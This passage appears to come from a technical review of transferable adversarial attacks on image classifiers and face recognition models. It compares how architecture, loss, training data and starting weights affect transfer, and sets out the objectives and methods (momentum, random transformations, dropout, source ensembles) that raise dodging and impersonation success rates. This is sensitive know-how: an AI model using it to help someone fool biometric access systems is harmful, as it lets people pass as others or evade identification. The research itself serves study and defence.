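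When a perturbation made for one model also fooled another, both models usually chose the same wrong class, which fits the idea that perturbations contain patterns of that class. But even closely related models sometimes made different mistakes. When two networks had the same design and starting weights, one-step attacks towards a chosen class led them to different mistakes about 20% of the time on one of the datasets. Larger perturbations increased the number of shared mistakes without reducing the number of different ones.

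Waseda and colleagues suggest that a perturbation can contain patterns of several classes, which each network weighs differently. To test this, they computed perturbations that pushed a ResNet-18 towards one wrong class and a VGG-16 towards another. More than 90% of them worked on both networks. They then trained new networks on the perturbed CIFAR-10 images, as in the relabelling experiment. With the ResNet-18's wrong classes as labels, the new networks reached 51% and 54% accuracy on ordinary photographs. With the VGG-16's wrong classes, one reached 71% but the other only 10.2%, about as good as guessing. So one image can contain useful patterns of two classes, but not every network can learn both.

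If this explanation is right, a perturbation computed on two networks together should favour patterns that many networks use. Waseda and colleagues compared perturbations computed on one network and on two, using 5,000 images. When they attacked only a ResNet-18, a VGG-16 classified 426 of the altered images as the class the attack targeted. When they added a DenseNet-121 to the attack, the number rose to 842. The combined attack also failed on the ResNet-18 much more often, for 1,988 images instead of 414, presumably because it no longer exploited patterns that only the ResNet-18 used.

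Dodging works whichever wrong answer the target model gives, but impersonation needs the target to make the same mistake as the source model. If a visitor's altered picture moves towards a colleague's embedding instead of Anna's, a system that compares it only with Anna's photograph will keep Anna's door shut, but one that searches everyone on file might let the visitor in as the colleague.

Waseda and colleagues' test on 100 similar-looking types of aircraft resembles face recognition more closely than their ten-class tests do. When they altered images to make a ResNet-18 identify a chosen aircraft, a VGG-16 that was fooled picked the same aircraft in only 6% to 10% of cases, compared with about 1% if its errors had been random. Impersonation may be easier in face recognition, because the altered photograph only has to pass a threshold and the attacker can aim directly at the person's embedding.

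### Why adversarially trained models make better sources

In Jiang and Chen's tests, perturbations transferred better to Swin-B when the source model had light adversarial training. This is puzzling if transfer comes from fragile patterns, because adversarial training teaches a network to ignore them. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found a similar advantage across a wider range of convolutional networks and transformers.

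They trained 36 network designs on perturbed ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 2 out of 255, and compared them with ordinary versions. The transfer tests used four small designs as sources and eight large ones as targets, each in both versions, with a budget of 16. The table shows the targets' accuracy on 2,000 perturbed photographs, averaged by type of network, so a lower number means better transfer. Without perturbations, the ordinary targets averaged 78.3% and the adversarially trained ones 64.3%.

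| Source and target | Ordinary source, ordinary target | Adversarially trained source, ordinary target | Ordinary source, adversarially trained target | Both adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional to convolutional | 27.3% | 22.2% | 46.7% | 9.0% |
| Convolutional to transformer | 52.4% | 34.7% | 54.9% | 19.3% |
| Transformer to convolutional | 41.1% | 34.3% | 49.4% | 23.8% |
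| Transformer to transformer | 33.9% | 39.5% | 48.3% | 6.9% |
| All pairs | 32.9% | 26.6% | 48.1% | 13.2% |

Adversarially training the source model helped attacks transfer to ordinarily trained targets, most of all when the source was a convolutional network and the target was a transformer. Adversarially trained targets resisted attacks from ordinary sources well but were very vulnerable to attacks from adversarially trained sources.

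The exceptions are pairs of closely related networks, where ordinarily trained sources produced stronger attacks than adversarially trained ones. Attacks from an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced an ordinary DenseNet-201 to 8.5% accuracy, compared with 12.0% for attacks from an adversarially trained DenseNet-121. The same happened between two EfficientNets and between the two transformers. Closely related networks seem to share fine patterns that adversarial training removes. An attacker who doesn't know the target's design can't count on having a closely related network.

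Awad and colleagues explain the general advantage with maps of the pixels that influenced each network. For a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and background. So perturbing the body should affect more networks than perturbing the texture. A few maps are weak evidence, though. Other differences could also contribute, because the ordinary networks came from a public library instead of the same training process.

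The result may still fit Ilyas and colleagues' account, because they define a robust feature relative to a perturbation budget. A pattern that survives a change of 2 out of 255 may not survive a change of 16. Adversarial training with a small budget could remove the most fragile patterns, which differ most between designs, and leave sturdier ones that a larger perturbation can still reverse. This would also explain why transfer fell again in Jiang and Chen's tests when the source model's training budget rose towards 8.

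Other work also makes the distinction between robust and non-robust features less clear. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same patterns as robust ones, and uses this to make perturbations towards a chosen class transfer better. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that perturbations optimised on several networks can develop features that people recognise.

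### Typical and rare faces

These experiments use classifiers of digits and everyday objects. Face models have a further reason to be similar, since they all learn to place photographs of the same person close together. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) tested how far this similarity goes. They took two face models, mixed each model's embeddings of the same reference images in the same proportions, and used a generator for each model to turn its mixture into a picture. A third face model then checked whether the two pictures showed the same person, as they should if the first two models arrange faces in the same way.

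They did this for 10,000 random sets of proportions. Almost all pairs matched when the reference images were generated faces that shared an attribute such as gender. A sizeable share matched when the references were randomly chosen real faces, and hardly any matched when they were images of random pixels. This is good evidence that the models represent the relationships between faces in similar ways, although generators that tend to produce typical faces could also make the pictures more alike.

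The agreement seems weaker for faces that are rare in the training data. Kim, Paik and colleagues computed dodging perturbations on one face model and tested them on another, using photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild and FairFace. More than 75% of the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild are white, as in the widely used training set MS1MV3, whereas more than 75% of the people in FairFace are not.

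| Budget | Test | Labeled Faces in the Wild | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | White-box | 26.4% | 89.9% |
| Smaller | Transfer | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| Larger | White-box | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Larger | Transfer | 87.6% | 5.3% |

With the larger budget, the attack fooled the source model on nearly every photograph in both sets, but transfer fell from 87.6% to 5.3% on FairFace. Kim, Paik and colleagues conclude that the two models' embedding spaces differ around faces like those in FairFace. The drop did not occur because FairFace photographs are harder to attack, since the source was much easier to fool on them with the smaller budget.

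The low transfer rate has other possible causes. If the second model's training data included few similar faces, the model might place those faces close together. An altered photograph would then still match the original even if the two models' gradients were similar. A white-box attack on the second model would help test this, but the comparison doesn't include one. FairFace may also differ from Labeled Faces in the Wild in pose, lighting and image quality. To isolate the effect of rarity, researchers would have to compare photographs of similar quality from groups that are common and uncommon in the models' training data.

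Two models could give the same similarity score for every pair of ordinary photographs and still react differently to faint noise in patterns that no camera produces. Nakkiran's networks had learned the same task from the same photographs, yet he could fool one of them without affecting the others.

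## Architecture, training loss and training data as causes of failed transfer

Nakkiran's networks shared a design and a training set. Face models in use often have much less in common, and may differ in backbone, training loss, training photographs and initial random weights. Any of these differences could make a perturbation fail on a second model. To separate their effects, researchers have to compare models that differ in only one respect, and few experiments on faces do so.

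### How backbone design could change the gradient

ResNet and its face version, IResNet, contain skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. The older VGG networks don't. Suppose a network has two blocks in a row, each of which takes in one number and puts out one number. Raising the input of the first block by 1 raises its output by 0.2, and raising the input of the second by 1 lowers its output by 0.3. Without skip connections, the combined effect is 0.2 × −0.3 = −0.06. With them, it is (1 + 0.2) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.84, so the same blocks now respond in the opposite direction. In general, if the two rates are *r*₁ and *r*₂, the combined rate with skip connections is

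$$(1+r_1)(1+r_2)=1+r_1+r_2+r_1r_2$$

The 1 comes from the route that bypasses both blocks, and the next two terms each come from a route that bypasses only one. Without skip connections, only the last term remains. A perturbation computed on a ResNet can therefore rely on routes that a VGG network doesn't have.

Backbones also shrink the image in different ways as they process it. Max pooling keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, so a small change to any of the others has no effect. Average pooling responds equally to all of them. Many networks instead move a filter two pixels at a time. A filter three pixels wide then covers some pixels once and others two or four times, which can leave a regular grid in the gradient. Networks that shrink the image at different layers have different grids.

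Input size also affects transfer. ArcFace takes crops 112 pixels wide and FaceNet takes crops 160 pixels wide, so software has to resize a photograph altered for one before the other can process it. Resizing mixes neighbouring pixels, which can cancel part of the perturbation. If the perturbation raised one pixel by 8 and lowered the next by 8, a new pixel halfway between them would have the same value as it would without the perturbation.

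A vision transformer uses attention to calculate how much weight each patch of an image should give to every other patch, then combines their contents using these weights. Changing a pixel alters both the contents of its patch and the weights. The borders between patches are fixed, so a pattern in the middle of a patch may have quite a different effect if it moves four pixels and straddles two patches. A convolutional filter responds to the pattern in much the same way in both places.

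These are good reasons to expect different gradients, but they don't show how much each feature matters. The face experiments below compare whole networks, which usually differ in several of these features at once.

### What FACESEC's attackers knew

In 2021, Tong and colleagues tried to measure how much an attacker gains from knowing the target's architecture or its training data. They attacked five closed-set systems that each recognized 100 people. They simulated an attacker who didn't know the architecture by computing perturbations on four models of other designs at once, and one who didn't know the training data by training the source model on a different set of photographs. The table gives the dodging success rate for repeated gradient steps, with perturbations limited to 8 out of 255.

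| Target | Attacker knows neither | Knows training photographs | Knows architecture | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 40% | 51% | 93% | 94% |
| FaceNet | 83% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| ArcFace18 | 87% | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| ArcFace50 | 87% | 90% | 81% | 99% |
| ArcFace101 | 81% | 78% | 86% | 96% |

Tong and colleagues concluded that knowing the architecture is much more important than knowing the training data. On average, knowing the training photographs raised the attacker's success rate by 3 percentage points, and knowing the architecture raised it by 16. The exception was ArcFace50, where the attacker who knew the architecture did slightly worse than the one who knew nothing. Each figure is based on only 100 test photographs, so a difference of a few points may be due to chance.

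The comparison is also uneven because the attacker who didn't know the architecture used four source models, while the attacker who knew it used one. Perturbations that fool several models usually transfer better. In their appendix, Tong and colleagues also tested single sources of a different design, trained on the target's own photographs. The best of these succeeded 16% of the time against VGGFace and 39% to 55% of the time against the other targets. The 55% rate was against ArcFace50, where a source with the same architecture succeeded 81% of the time. Using four models therefore hid part of the advantage of a matching architecture. For impersonation, knowing the architecture still gave a higher average success rate (58%) than knowing the training photographs and using four models (22%).

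A more serious problem affects the conclusion itself. Tong and colleagues started each closed-set model from a public face model of the same design rather than from random weights, then added a final layer with 100 outputs and trained it on the 100 people. A source with the target's architecture therefore very likely started from the same weights as the target, and it was trained on different photographs of the same 100 people. The attacker who was supposed to know only the architecture had a source that resembled the target in almost every way.

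Tests on open-set systems, also in the appendix, help show how much this matters. Tong and colleagues compared two FaceNet models that have the same architecture but learned from different collections of people. One is the public model, trained on CASIA-WebFace, and the other is a model they trained on VGGFace2. The table compares both with the closed-set FaceNet.

| Change to the photograph | Closed-set FaceNet, source of same design | Open-set, second FaceNet to public FaceNet | Open-set, public FaceNet to second FaceNet |
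|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise | 100% | 94% | 47% |
| Patterned eyeglass frames | 90% | 61% | 40% |
| Stickers on cheeks and forehead | 92% | 15% | 1% |

The stickers transferred almost perfectly in the closed-set test but hardly at all in the open-set test. This is surprising because transferred attacks generally fooled open-set systems more easily. A shared architecture evidently isn't enough to make stickers transfer. The closed-set result probably depended on the shared starting weights, the shared people, or both.

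For faint noise, Tong and colleagues cite the 94% success rate from one FaceNet to the other as evidence that architecture matters. They contrast it with rates of 43% to 59% among three ArcFace models that have the same training data but different depths. But the rate in the other direction between the two FaceNets was 47%, which is within the ArcFace range. Perturbations computed on VGGFace, which has a very different design, fooled the second FaceNet almost as often, at 41%. The impersonation results support their view better, with rates of 70% and 67% between the FaceNets and 31% to 60% among the ArcFace models. Architecture still seems to matter in these tests, but much less than the closed-set results suggest.

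### Changing one factor at a time

In *ReFace*, Hussain, Huster and colleagues (2022) ran a more controlled experiment, training all their face models on the same dataset, VGGFace2. They used two convolutional designs (ResNet and Inception-v4) and two losses (SphereFace, which uses an angular margin as ArcFace does, and the older DeepID). They trained a separate network to produce the perturbations, rather than computing gradient steps for each photograph, with a budget of about 8 out of 255.

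The table gives the share of altered photographs that the target models still matched to the right person in a gallery of 100 people. Each figure outside the white-box column is an average over four or six target models. Without an attack, these averages were between 77% and 82%.

| Source | White-box | Same design and loss, different starting weights | Same design, different loss | Different design |
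|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, SphereFace | 0.0% | 18.0% | 19.4% | 44.0% |
| ResNet, DeepID | 0.0% | 12.6% | 17.4% | 41.0% (loss also differs) |
| Inception, SphereFace | 0.0% | 16.4% | not tested | 26.7% |

Changing the loss added only 1 to 5 points beyond the effect of changing the starting weights alone. Changing the architecture while keeping the loss added 10 points when the source was an Inception network and 26 when it was a ResNet. In the LowKey matrix, changing the backbone family also weakened the attack far more than changing the head.

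Starting weights also affect transfer and deserve more attention than they usually get. Models with the same design, loss and training data as the source, but different starting weights, still recognised 13% to 18% of the people whom the source could no longer recognise at all. Researchers who compare one ResNet with one Inception network therefore overstate the effect of architecture if they attribute the whole loss of transfer to it, because two ResNets would also have differed. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing attacks often overlook the benefits of using source models with diverse starting weights.

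The starting weights might matter even more with ordinary gradient attacks. Hussain and colleagues' perturbation network has to learn changes that work on many photographs, and its perturbations transferred much better than those from repeated gradient steps. The network may therefore have avoided some of the source model's peculiarities.

*Adversarial Mask* adds evidence on network depth, though it used a bold printed pattern instead of faint noise. All nine target models have ResNet backbones. A pattern computed on a 100-layer ArcFace model lowered average similarity to about 0.1 on that model, 0.17 on a 50-layer version, 0.18 on a 34-layer version and 0.28 on an 18-layer version. The effect weakened as the difference in depth grew, but even the 18-layer figure was well below the 0.45 for masks printed with an ordinary face.

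The same experiment found weaker transfer from a model trained with the MagFace loss to models trained with ArcFace and CosFace. This does not necessarily contradict *ReFace*, because the loss may not be the cause. The ArcFace and CosFace models came from one research project and the MagFace model from another, so the training data or procedure could also differ. The optimised patterns had similar outlines for all three losses, but the MagFace pattern had completely different colours.

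### Resistance is not the same as dissimilarity

Yang and colleagues also tested the effects of backbone and loss separately. They trained six backbones, with 1.2 million to 40 million weights, using CosFace's loss, and compared five losses on one backbone, IResNet50. They concluded that architecture affects robustness more than the loss does and that larger backbones usually resist attacks better. More accurate models were not much more robust.

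This supports the importance of architecture, but it doesn't show that the source and target models are dissimilar. A transferred perturbation does less damage to a target with a smaller gradient, however well the two models' gradients align. A larger backbone may therefore seem dissimilar to the source when it only responds weakly to small perturbations from any model.

A transferred perturbation may fail partly because the target model resists adversarial noise in general. Researchers can check for this by running a white-box attack on each target and comparing its effect with that of the transferred perturbation. If even the white-box attack requires twice the usual perturbation budget, the target's resistance explains part of the failure.

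The training loss creates a similar difficulty because it affects the match threshold, which varied widely among Yang and colleagues' five models with the same backbone. The same drop in similarity could therefore prevent a match on some of these models but not on others. Hussain and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only which person in the gallery was closest, which may be one reason the loss had so little effect in their test.

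### How much does the training data matter?

The evidence on training data is weaker than the evidence on architecture. *FACESEC*'s closed-set test compared different photographs of the same people, so its average gain of 3 points is weak evidence about models trained on different people. Its two FaceNets were trained on different people, but the results were 94% in one direction and 47% in the other.

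Zhong and Deng compared models with the same backbone trained on four face datasets, which comes closer to isolating the effect of training data. Even in the most favourable combination, about a third of impersonations failed to transfer. Models with the same design can therefore differ substantially after training on different data. However, some of that difference may come from the starting weights, and the *ReFace* results suggest this share could be considerable.

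The effect of training data may also depend on whose photograph the attacker alters. Kim, Paik and colleagues found that perturbations transferred far less for faces that are rare in training datasets. Two models trained on datasets with the same gaps might still represent these rare faces differently. An experiment that used only photographs of celebrities would not reveal this difference in transfer.

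### Almost no transfer and almost complete transfer

Cilloni, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Ulixes*, found very little transfer between different face systems. They computed perturbations on five models: two FaceNets trained on different datasets, two VGGFace models with different backbones, and Facebook's DeepFace. They then measured how much these perturbations reduced verification accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild.

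Perturbations generated from either FaceNet model reduced the accuracy of both FaceNet models by 76%, while those from either VGGFace model reduced the accuracy of both VGGFace models by 27% to 29%. For every other pairing of source and target model, perturbations from a single source reduced the target's accuracy by no more than 7%.

Architecture may not be the only factor that determines transfer. One of the VGGFace models uses VGG-16 and the other uses ResNet50, and only ResNet50 has skip connections. If perturbations transfer freely between these two models, something other than the backbone must be responsible, such as similar training photographs.

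The two FaceNets matched each other exactly in the percentage of accuracy they lost under each of the ten attacks in the test, and so did the two VGGFace models. Separately trained networks are unlikely to agree so closely. The tests may have loaded the same model twice, in which case the results within each pair are not evidence of transfer.

The poor transfer between groups is easier to explain. Cilloni and colleagues designed *Ulixes* to make changes people can't see, and one version altered each colour value by an average of only about 1.5 steps out of 255. The method also stops once the embedding has moved far enough on the source model, which leaves little margin if the effect is weaker on another model. Cilloni and colleagues also suggest that transfer suffered because the models learned different representations of faces, and that resizing the pictures for each model may have damaged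 the perturbations.

*Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack at the other extreme, which transferred well to other models. Face-swapping software puts one person's face into a picture of another, and it usually relies on a face recognition network to capture the first person's identity. The attack alters photographs so that this network captures the wrong identity. Lyu and colleagues computed the changes on ArcFace models, then used three other face models to measure how similar the altered photographs were to the originals. Average similarity fell by 0.980 on CosFace, 0.979 on SphereFace and 0.988 on ElasticFace. Since the similarity starts at 1, the altered photographs ended up about as similar to the originals as photographs of strangers would be.

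This is strong evidence that a change computed on ArcFace models can work on models trained with other losses. It is much weaker evidence about the transfer of faint noise from one model to another, for several reasons:

- The noise had a budget of only about 5 out of 255, but the method also relights the face, and the budget doesn't limit that change.
- The main experiments used eight ArcFace models as sources, with four ResNet depths and two training datasets. A perturbation that works on all eight is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one.
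- Lyu and colleagues smoothed the gradients across neighbouring pixels, which greatly improved transfer in their tests.

They did not test noise alone on the three face models, but they did on face-swapping software. On one such program, MegaGAN, noise alone succeeded for 44% of photographs, relighting alone for 54% and the two together for 80%. An alteration counted as successful if, in a search of 1,000 people, the person in the altered photograph was no longer the closest match to the swapped picture. Relighting therefore contributed at least as much as the noise.

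Lyu and colleagues also don't state the backbones or training data of the three face models. The public versions of CosFace and SphereFace that Yang and colleagues tested have a 20-layer backbone that isn't an IResNet. If Lyu and colleagues used the same versions, their perturbations transferred between models with different architectures. The result would be less surprising if the targets had ResNet backbones and similar training photographs.

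The *Ulixes* and face-swapping results can both be right. One attack used a single source and a tiny change that stopped early, while the other used eight sources and changed the lighting of the whole face. These differences may explain more of the gap than any difference between the face models.

### Convolutional and transformer face models

All the face experiments above that specify a backbone use a convolutional one. They compare related architectures, such as ResNet and Inception, which differ from each other much less than either differs from a transformer. Results from everyday photographs suggest that this larger difference could greatly affect transfer. In Awad and colleagues' tests with ordinarily trained networks, perturbations made on convolutional networks did far more damage to other convolutional networks than to transformers. The gap between the two kinds of target was smaller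 when the perturbations were made on transformers.

These figures may not apply to faces. Because face images are aligned, the borders between a transformer's patches cut through nearly the same parts of every face. Two transformers with the same patch size might therefore share sensitivities that a convolutional network lacks. But alignment could also lead both kinds of network to rely on the same areas of the face, which would help perturbations transfer between them.

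Transformers also differ from one another. In Jiang and Chen's tests, ViT-B/16 had a much steadier gradient than Swin-B. Some face models use ViT and others use Swin, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

To measure how attention affects transfer, researchers could train an IResNet and a transformer on the same aligned photographs with the same loss, then compute perturbations on each model under the same size limit and test them on the other. They would need several copies of each model, trained from different starting weights. Otherwise they could not tell how much of the lost transfer came from the change of architecture and how much would have occurred between two copies of the same network.

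## Methods that make perturbations less specific to one model

A perturbation may fail on a second model because the source model's gradient is noisy, changes from step to step, or reflects quirks of that one network. Researchers have developed methods to reduce each of these problems. If a method reduces one of them and perturbations then transfer much better, that problem was probably an important cause of the failures.

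### Momentum

In a plain repeated attack, each step follows only the latest gradient. Momentum adds in the earlier ones. The attacker keeps a running total *m* and updates it at every step:

$$m_{t+1}=\mu\,m_t+\frac{\nabla_x s(x_t)}{\|\nabla_x s(x_t)\|_1}$$

The division rescales the gradient so that the absolute values of its entries add up to 1, and μ sets how quickly older gradients lose influence. The attacker then changes each colour value according to the sign of its running total.

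Suppose the rescaled gradient for one colour value alternates between 30 and −20 millionths over four steps. Without momentum, the value moves back and forth and ends where it began. If μ is 1, the running total is 30, 10, 40 and then 20 millionths, which is always positive, so all four steps go the same way. Momentum cancels only what changes between steps, so an effect specific to the source model still builds up if it pushes a pixel in the same direction every time.

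### Random transformations of the photograph

An attacker can also replace the similarity with its average over random transformations *T* of the altered photograph, such as small shifts, rotations and changes of size. For dodging, the objective becomes

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[\cos\big(f(T(x+\delta)),\,b_{\text{own}}\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every } i$$

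Expectation over transformation optimizes a perturbation for its average effect across random transformations of the photograph. Attackers estimate this average from several transformations at each step, or use one new transformation per step so that the averaging happens over many steps. A common version, input diversity, randomly resizes the photograph and pads it back to its original size.

Some patterns fool a network only when they line up with the grid on which it samples the image. Shifting the image by a pixel or two breaks that alignment, so these patterns contribute little to a gradient averaged over shifted copies. Averaging also tends to cancel random noise in the gradient.

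Input diversity does not always help perturbations transfer. Jiang and Chen tested it on ImageNet photographs. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source, it raised the average success rate on four other models from 44.0% to 58.6%, but it lowered the rate from 76.0% to 65.7% when the source was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which was already a better source.

Noise in the gradient may explain the difference. The transformations changed the gradient's direction by a similar amount on both kinds of model. But averaging over 20 of them made the gradient less variable on all six ordinary models and more variable on eight of the nine adversarially trained ones, which had little noise to remove. This explanation doesn't fit one model, where averaging made the gradient less variable but input diversity still lowered the success rate by 6.6 percentage points.

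In a separate test on ordinary sources, shifting the photograph raised the success rate by about 8.5 points, and resizing it raised the rate by 4.4 points.

Cherepanova and colleagues applied a simple version of the same idea to faces in LowKey, which averages over a blurred and an unblurred copy of the altered photograph. When they blurred all photographs before recognition, the face models still ranked the right person first for 13% to 23% of probes if the attack had left out the blurred copy, but for at most 1% if it had included it. Without that copy, the perturbation evidently relied on fine patterns that blur removes.

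### Random changes inside the source model

DFANet, which Zhong and Deng introduced in 2020, varies the network instead of the photograph. At each step, it sets a random selection of the values inside the convolutional layers to zero, a technique called dropout, and computes the gradient through what remains. Each step therefore uses a slightly different model, so a perturbation that depends on a few particular internal values stops working. The dropout rate must be high enough to make the variants differ, but low enough that they can still recognise faces and produce useful gradients.

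Zhong and Deng tested the method in three experiments, each with four models that differed in one main respect: training photographs, loss or architecture. They ran impersonation attacks on 10,000 pairs of photographs, with a perturbation budget of 10 out of 255. The table shows the average success rate over the twelve source-target combinations in each experiment.

| Attack on embeddings | Different training photographs | Different losses | Different architectures |
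|---|---|---|---|
| Plain repeated steps | 27.8% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| With momentum | 39.1% | 39.2% | 37.1% |
| With dropout | 63.5% | 64.4% | 48.1% |
| With momentum and random transformations | 78.7% | 85.6% | 81.9% |
| With all three | 88.3% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

Zhong and Deng attacked embeddings because plain repeated attacks on labels had averaged only 11.2% between models with different training photographs.

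Momentum helped moderately, so changes in the gradient between steps were only part of the problem. Random transformations and dropout each helped much more, but their effects overlap. Dropout alone raised the plain attack's success rate by 29 to 40 points, but added only 5 to 10 points when the attack already used momentum and transformations. Some of the difference is a ceiling effect, because those success rates were already high.

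Plain perturbations transferred worst between models with different architectures, but with all three methods they transferred about as well as between models with different training photographs. The models must have shared weaknesses that the plain gradient missed, because otherwise no change to the attack on the source model could have helped so much.

Zhong and Deng also found direct evidence of overfitting. For 100 pairs of photographs, they measured the distance between the altered photograph's embedding and the chosen person's during the attack. Transformations and dropout left the altered photographs further from that person on the source model than plain steps did, but closer on three other models. With all three methods combined, the distances were almost the same on the source model and the others.

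The dropout attacks ran for 1,500 steps, compared with about 13 for the plain attack. The extra steps alone don't explain the gain, because the plain and momentum attacks barely improved when Zhong and Deng ran them for 1,500 steps too.

### Several source models

An attacker with *K* face models can attack them all at once. For dodging, the objective is a weighted sum of the similarities:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\cos\big(f_k(x+\delta),\,b_k\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every } i$$

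Here *f*ₖ is the *k*-th source model, *b*ₖ is its embedding of the stored photograph, and the weights *w*ₖ add up to 1. The gradient of the sum is the weighted average of the models' gradients. At each pixel, this average stays large if the models' gradients have the same sign, but they partly cancel if their signs differ.

A simplified calculation gives a sense of the gain. Suppose each model's gradient has length 1 and consists of a part common to all models and a part of its own, and that these individual parts are unrelated. If any two models' gradients have a cosine of *r*, the average gradient of *K* sources has a cosine with a new model's gradient of

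$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r+(1-r)/K}}$$

With *r* at 0.02, a typical value for ImageNet classifiers, one source gives 0.02 and four give 0.039. Even an unlimited number of sources would give only 0.14, because the target's gradient has a part that no source shares. The calculation also assumes that the sources share no quirks. If they all learned the same quirk from the same training photographs, averaging would preserve it.

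LowKey computes its attack on four models together, the 152-layer ones from the matrix of eight described earlier, which pair each backbone family with each head. After this attack, rank-50 accuracy was between 0.6% and 5.5% across all eight models, and between 2.4% and 4.2% on the four 50-layer models, which the attack had not used. The table compares the results on the 50-layer models with those of attacks computed on one 152-layer model at a time.

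| Target left out of the ensemble | Ensemble | Best single source | Average of the four single sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-50, ArcFace | 3.0% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| IR-50, CosFace | 2.4% | 1.6% | 15.3% |
| RN-50, ArcFace | 3.1% | 5.2% | 16.4% |
| RN-50, CosFace | 4.2% | 6.9% | 19.0% |

For the two IR targets, one well-chosen source did slightly better than the ensemble. The ensemble's main advantage is that the attacker doesn't need to know which source to choose. But the four models left out have the same backbone families, heads and training photographs as the four used, and differ mainly in depth. The result is therefore good evidence that averaging removes quirks of individual networks, but weak evidence of how well the ensemble would work against targets from outside this group.

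### Training extra source models

Attackers may have only one suitable face model, and developers often release the backbone without its head. Zhou, Yin and colleagues presented a method at CVPR 2025 that trains more models for the attacker to use. It adds a new head to the public backbone and trains both, then trains a second copy of the backbone from random weights. The attacker saves versions at several points in both runs and attacks them together. In a second stage, the method makes small changes inside these models that work against the perturbation, which then has to succeed despite them.

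The tests used impersonation attacks on Labeled Faces in the Wild, with a perturbation budget of 10 out of 255, 200 steps, and thresholds set for a false acceptance rate of one in 1,000. The source model was MobileFace. The last column gives the average for adversarially trained versions of four face models.

| Attack | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet | Adversarially trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
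| Plain repeated steps | 5.3% | 73.4% | 7.5% | 5.2% |
| Dropout (DFANet) | 7.0% | 86.4% | 11.9% | 7.7% |
| Input diversity | 18.4% | 97.3% | 32.9% | 19.4% |
| Original model and the final version from each run | 20.3% | 86.7% | 33.6% | 17.8% |
| Versions saved throughout training | 35.9% | 91.3% | 67.9% | 32.9% |
| The same, with opposing changes inside the models | 67.7% | 98.2% | 90.8% | 59.0% |

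The success rate on IR152 rose from 5.3% to 67.7%, even though the attacker still started from one public model. Like the *ReFace* results on starting weights, this suggests that much of the original failure came from dependence on one set of weights.

The individual steps are harder to interpret. Versions from throughout training worked better than final versions alone, but there were also more of them, so the test doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of number. There is also no test with the same number of models but no random starting weights. Zhou, Yin and colleagues compare their method with LGV, an earlier one that collects versions only from a pretrained starting point. LGV is a poor baseline, though, because it succeeded only 19.6% of the time on IRSE50, compared with 73.4% for the plain attack.

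Dropout helped much less here than in Zhong and Deng's experiments. The smaller number of steps may be one reason. The source model may be another, because a MobileNet was also the weakest source for dropout in their architecture test.

### Features that other models might use

Li and Shao's *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* addresses a different suspected cause. Gradient maps suggest that face models rely on different parts of the face, so an attack on one model may not disrupt the features another model uses. Because the source model's map shifts as an attack adds noise, the method records a series of maps in a middle layer, adds them up and attacks all the recorded features together.

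Li and Shao tested three groups of four models with a budget of 8 out of 255. The table shows the average impersonation success rate over the twelve source-target combinations in each group.

| Difference between source and target | Momentum | Combined feature maps | Combined feature maps and input diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss only | 80.8% | 84.3% | 87.3% |
| Backbone only | 76.6% | 81.6% | 84.2% |
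| Backbone and loss | 48.3% | 53.0% | 57.7% |

The combined maps added only 3 to 5 points in each group, and the gain was about the same where the models differ most as elsewhere. We would expect a larger gain there if reliance on different features were the main obstacle. The method might also be poor at finding the features that other models use, because it can only record features that the source model responds to.

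### How different were the targets?

A high success rate on a model that wasn't used to create the perturbations does not show that the attack works on unrelated models. In the CVPR experiment, even plain perturbations from MobileFace succeeded 73.4% of the time on IRSE50 but only 5.3% of the time on IR152. Both targets have ResNet-type backbones, so the backbone family can't explain the gap. MobileFace and IRSE50 may have been trained on similar data or with a similar procedure. The gains on IR152 and FaceNet are therefore better evidence of transfer to unrelated models than the 98.2% on IRSE50.

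Zhou, Yin and colleagues also used FaceNet as the source model to attack six models trained with other methods, including ArcFace and MagFace. Their attack succeeded 77% to 89% of the time, compared with 57% to 70% for an earlier attack that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image. This makes it less likely that the gains depend on a particular pairing of source and target models. But they don't name any transformers among their targets, so the results provide little evidence about transfer between convolutional and transformer face models.

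Later work often keeps the same basic design. *Adv-TGD* (2026), which uses an image generator for impersonation, optimises each picture on three face models and tests it on a fourth. Leaving one model out prevents the attacker from using its gradient, but that model may still have been trained on the same photographs as the other three.

Large perturbation budgets can also hide differences between models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), which studies general image models, warns that the common test budget of 16 out of 255 can overstate transfer. It adds stricter tests to reduce errors caused by distortion alone.

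### Remaining failures and costs

Attacks designed to transfer can still fail in most attempts. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) computed perturbations on one public ArcFace model and tested them on systems submitted by competing teams. One attack combined gradients from several scaled copies of each photograph. On the three most accurate systems, it succeeded in 14% to 22% of dodging attempts and 6% to 11% of impersonation attempts. A grid of black lines, which requires no source model, prevented matches in 71% to 73% of cases.

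However, the best of these systems blurred each photograph as a defence and the other two used a second network to restore it, so the low success rates don't measure only the differences between face models. On a fourth system the attack appeared to succeed more than 40% of the time, but that system had an error rate of 39% even on unaltered photographs.

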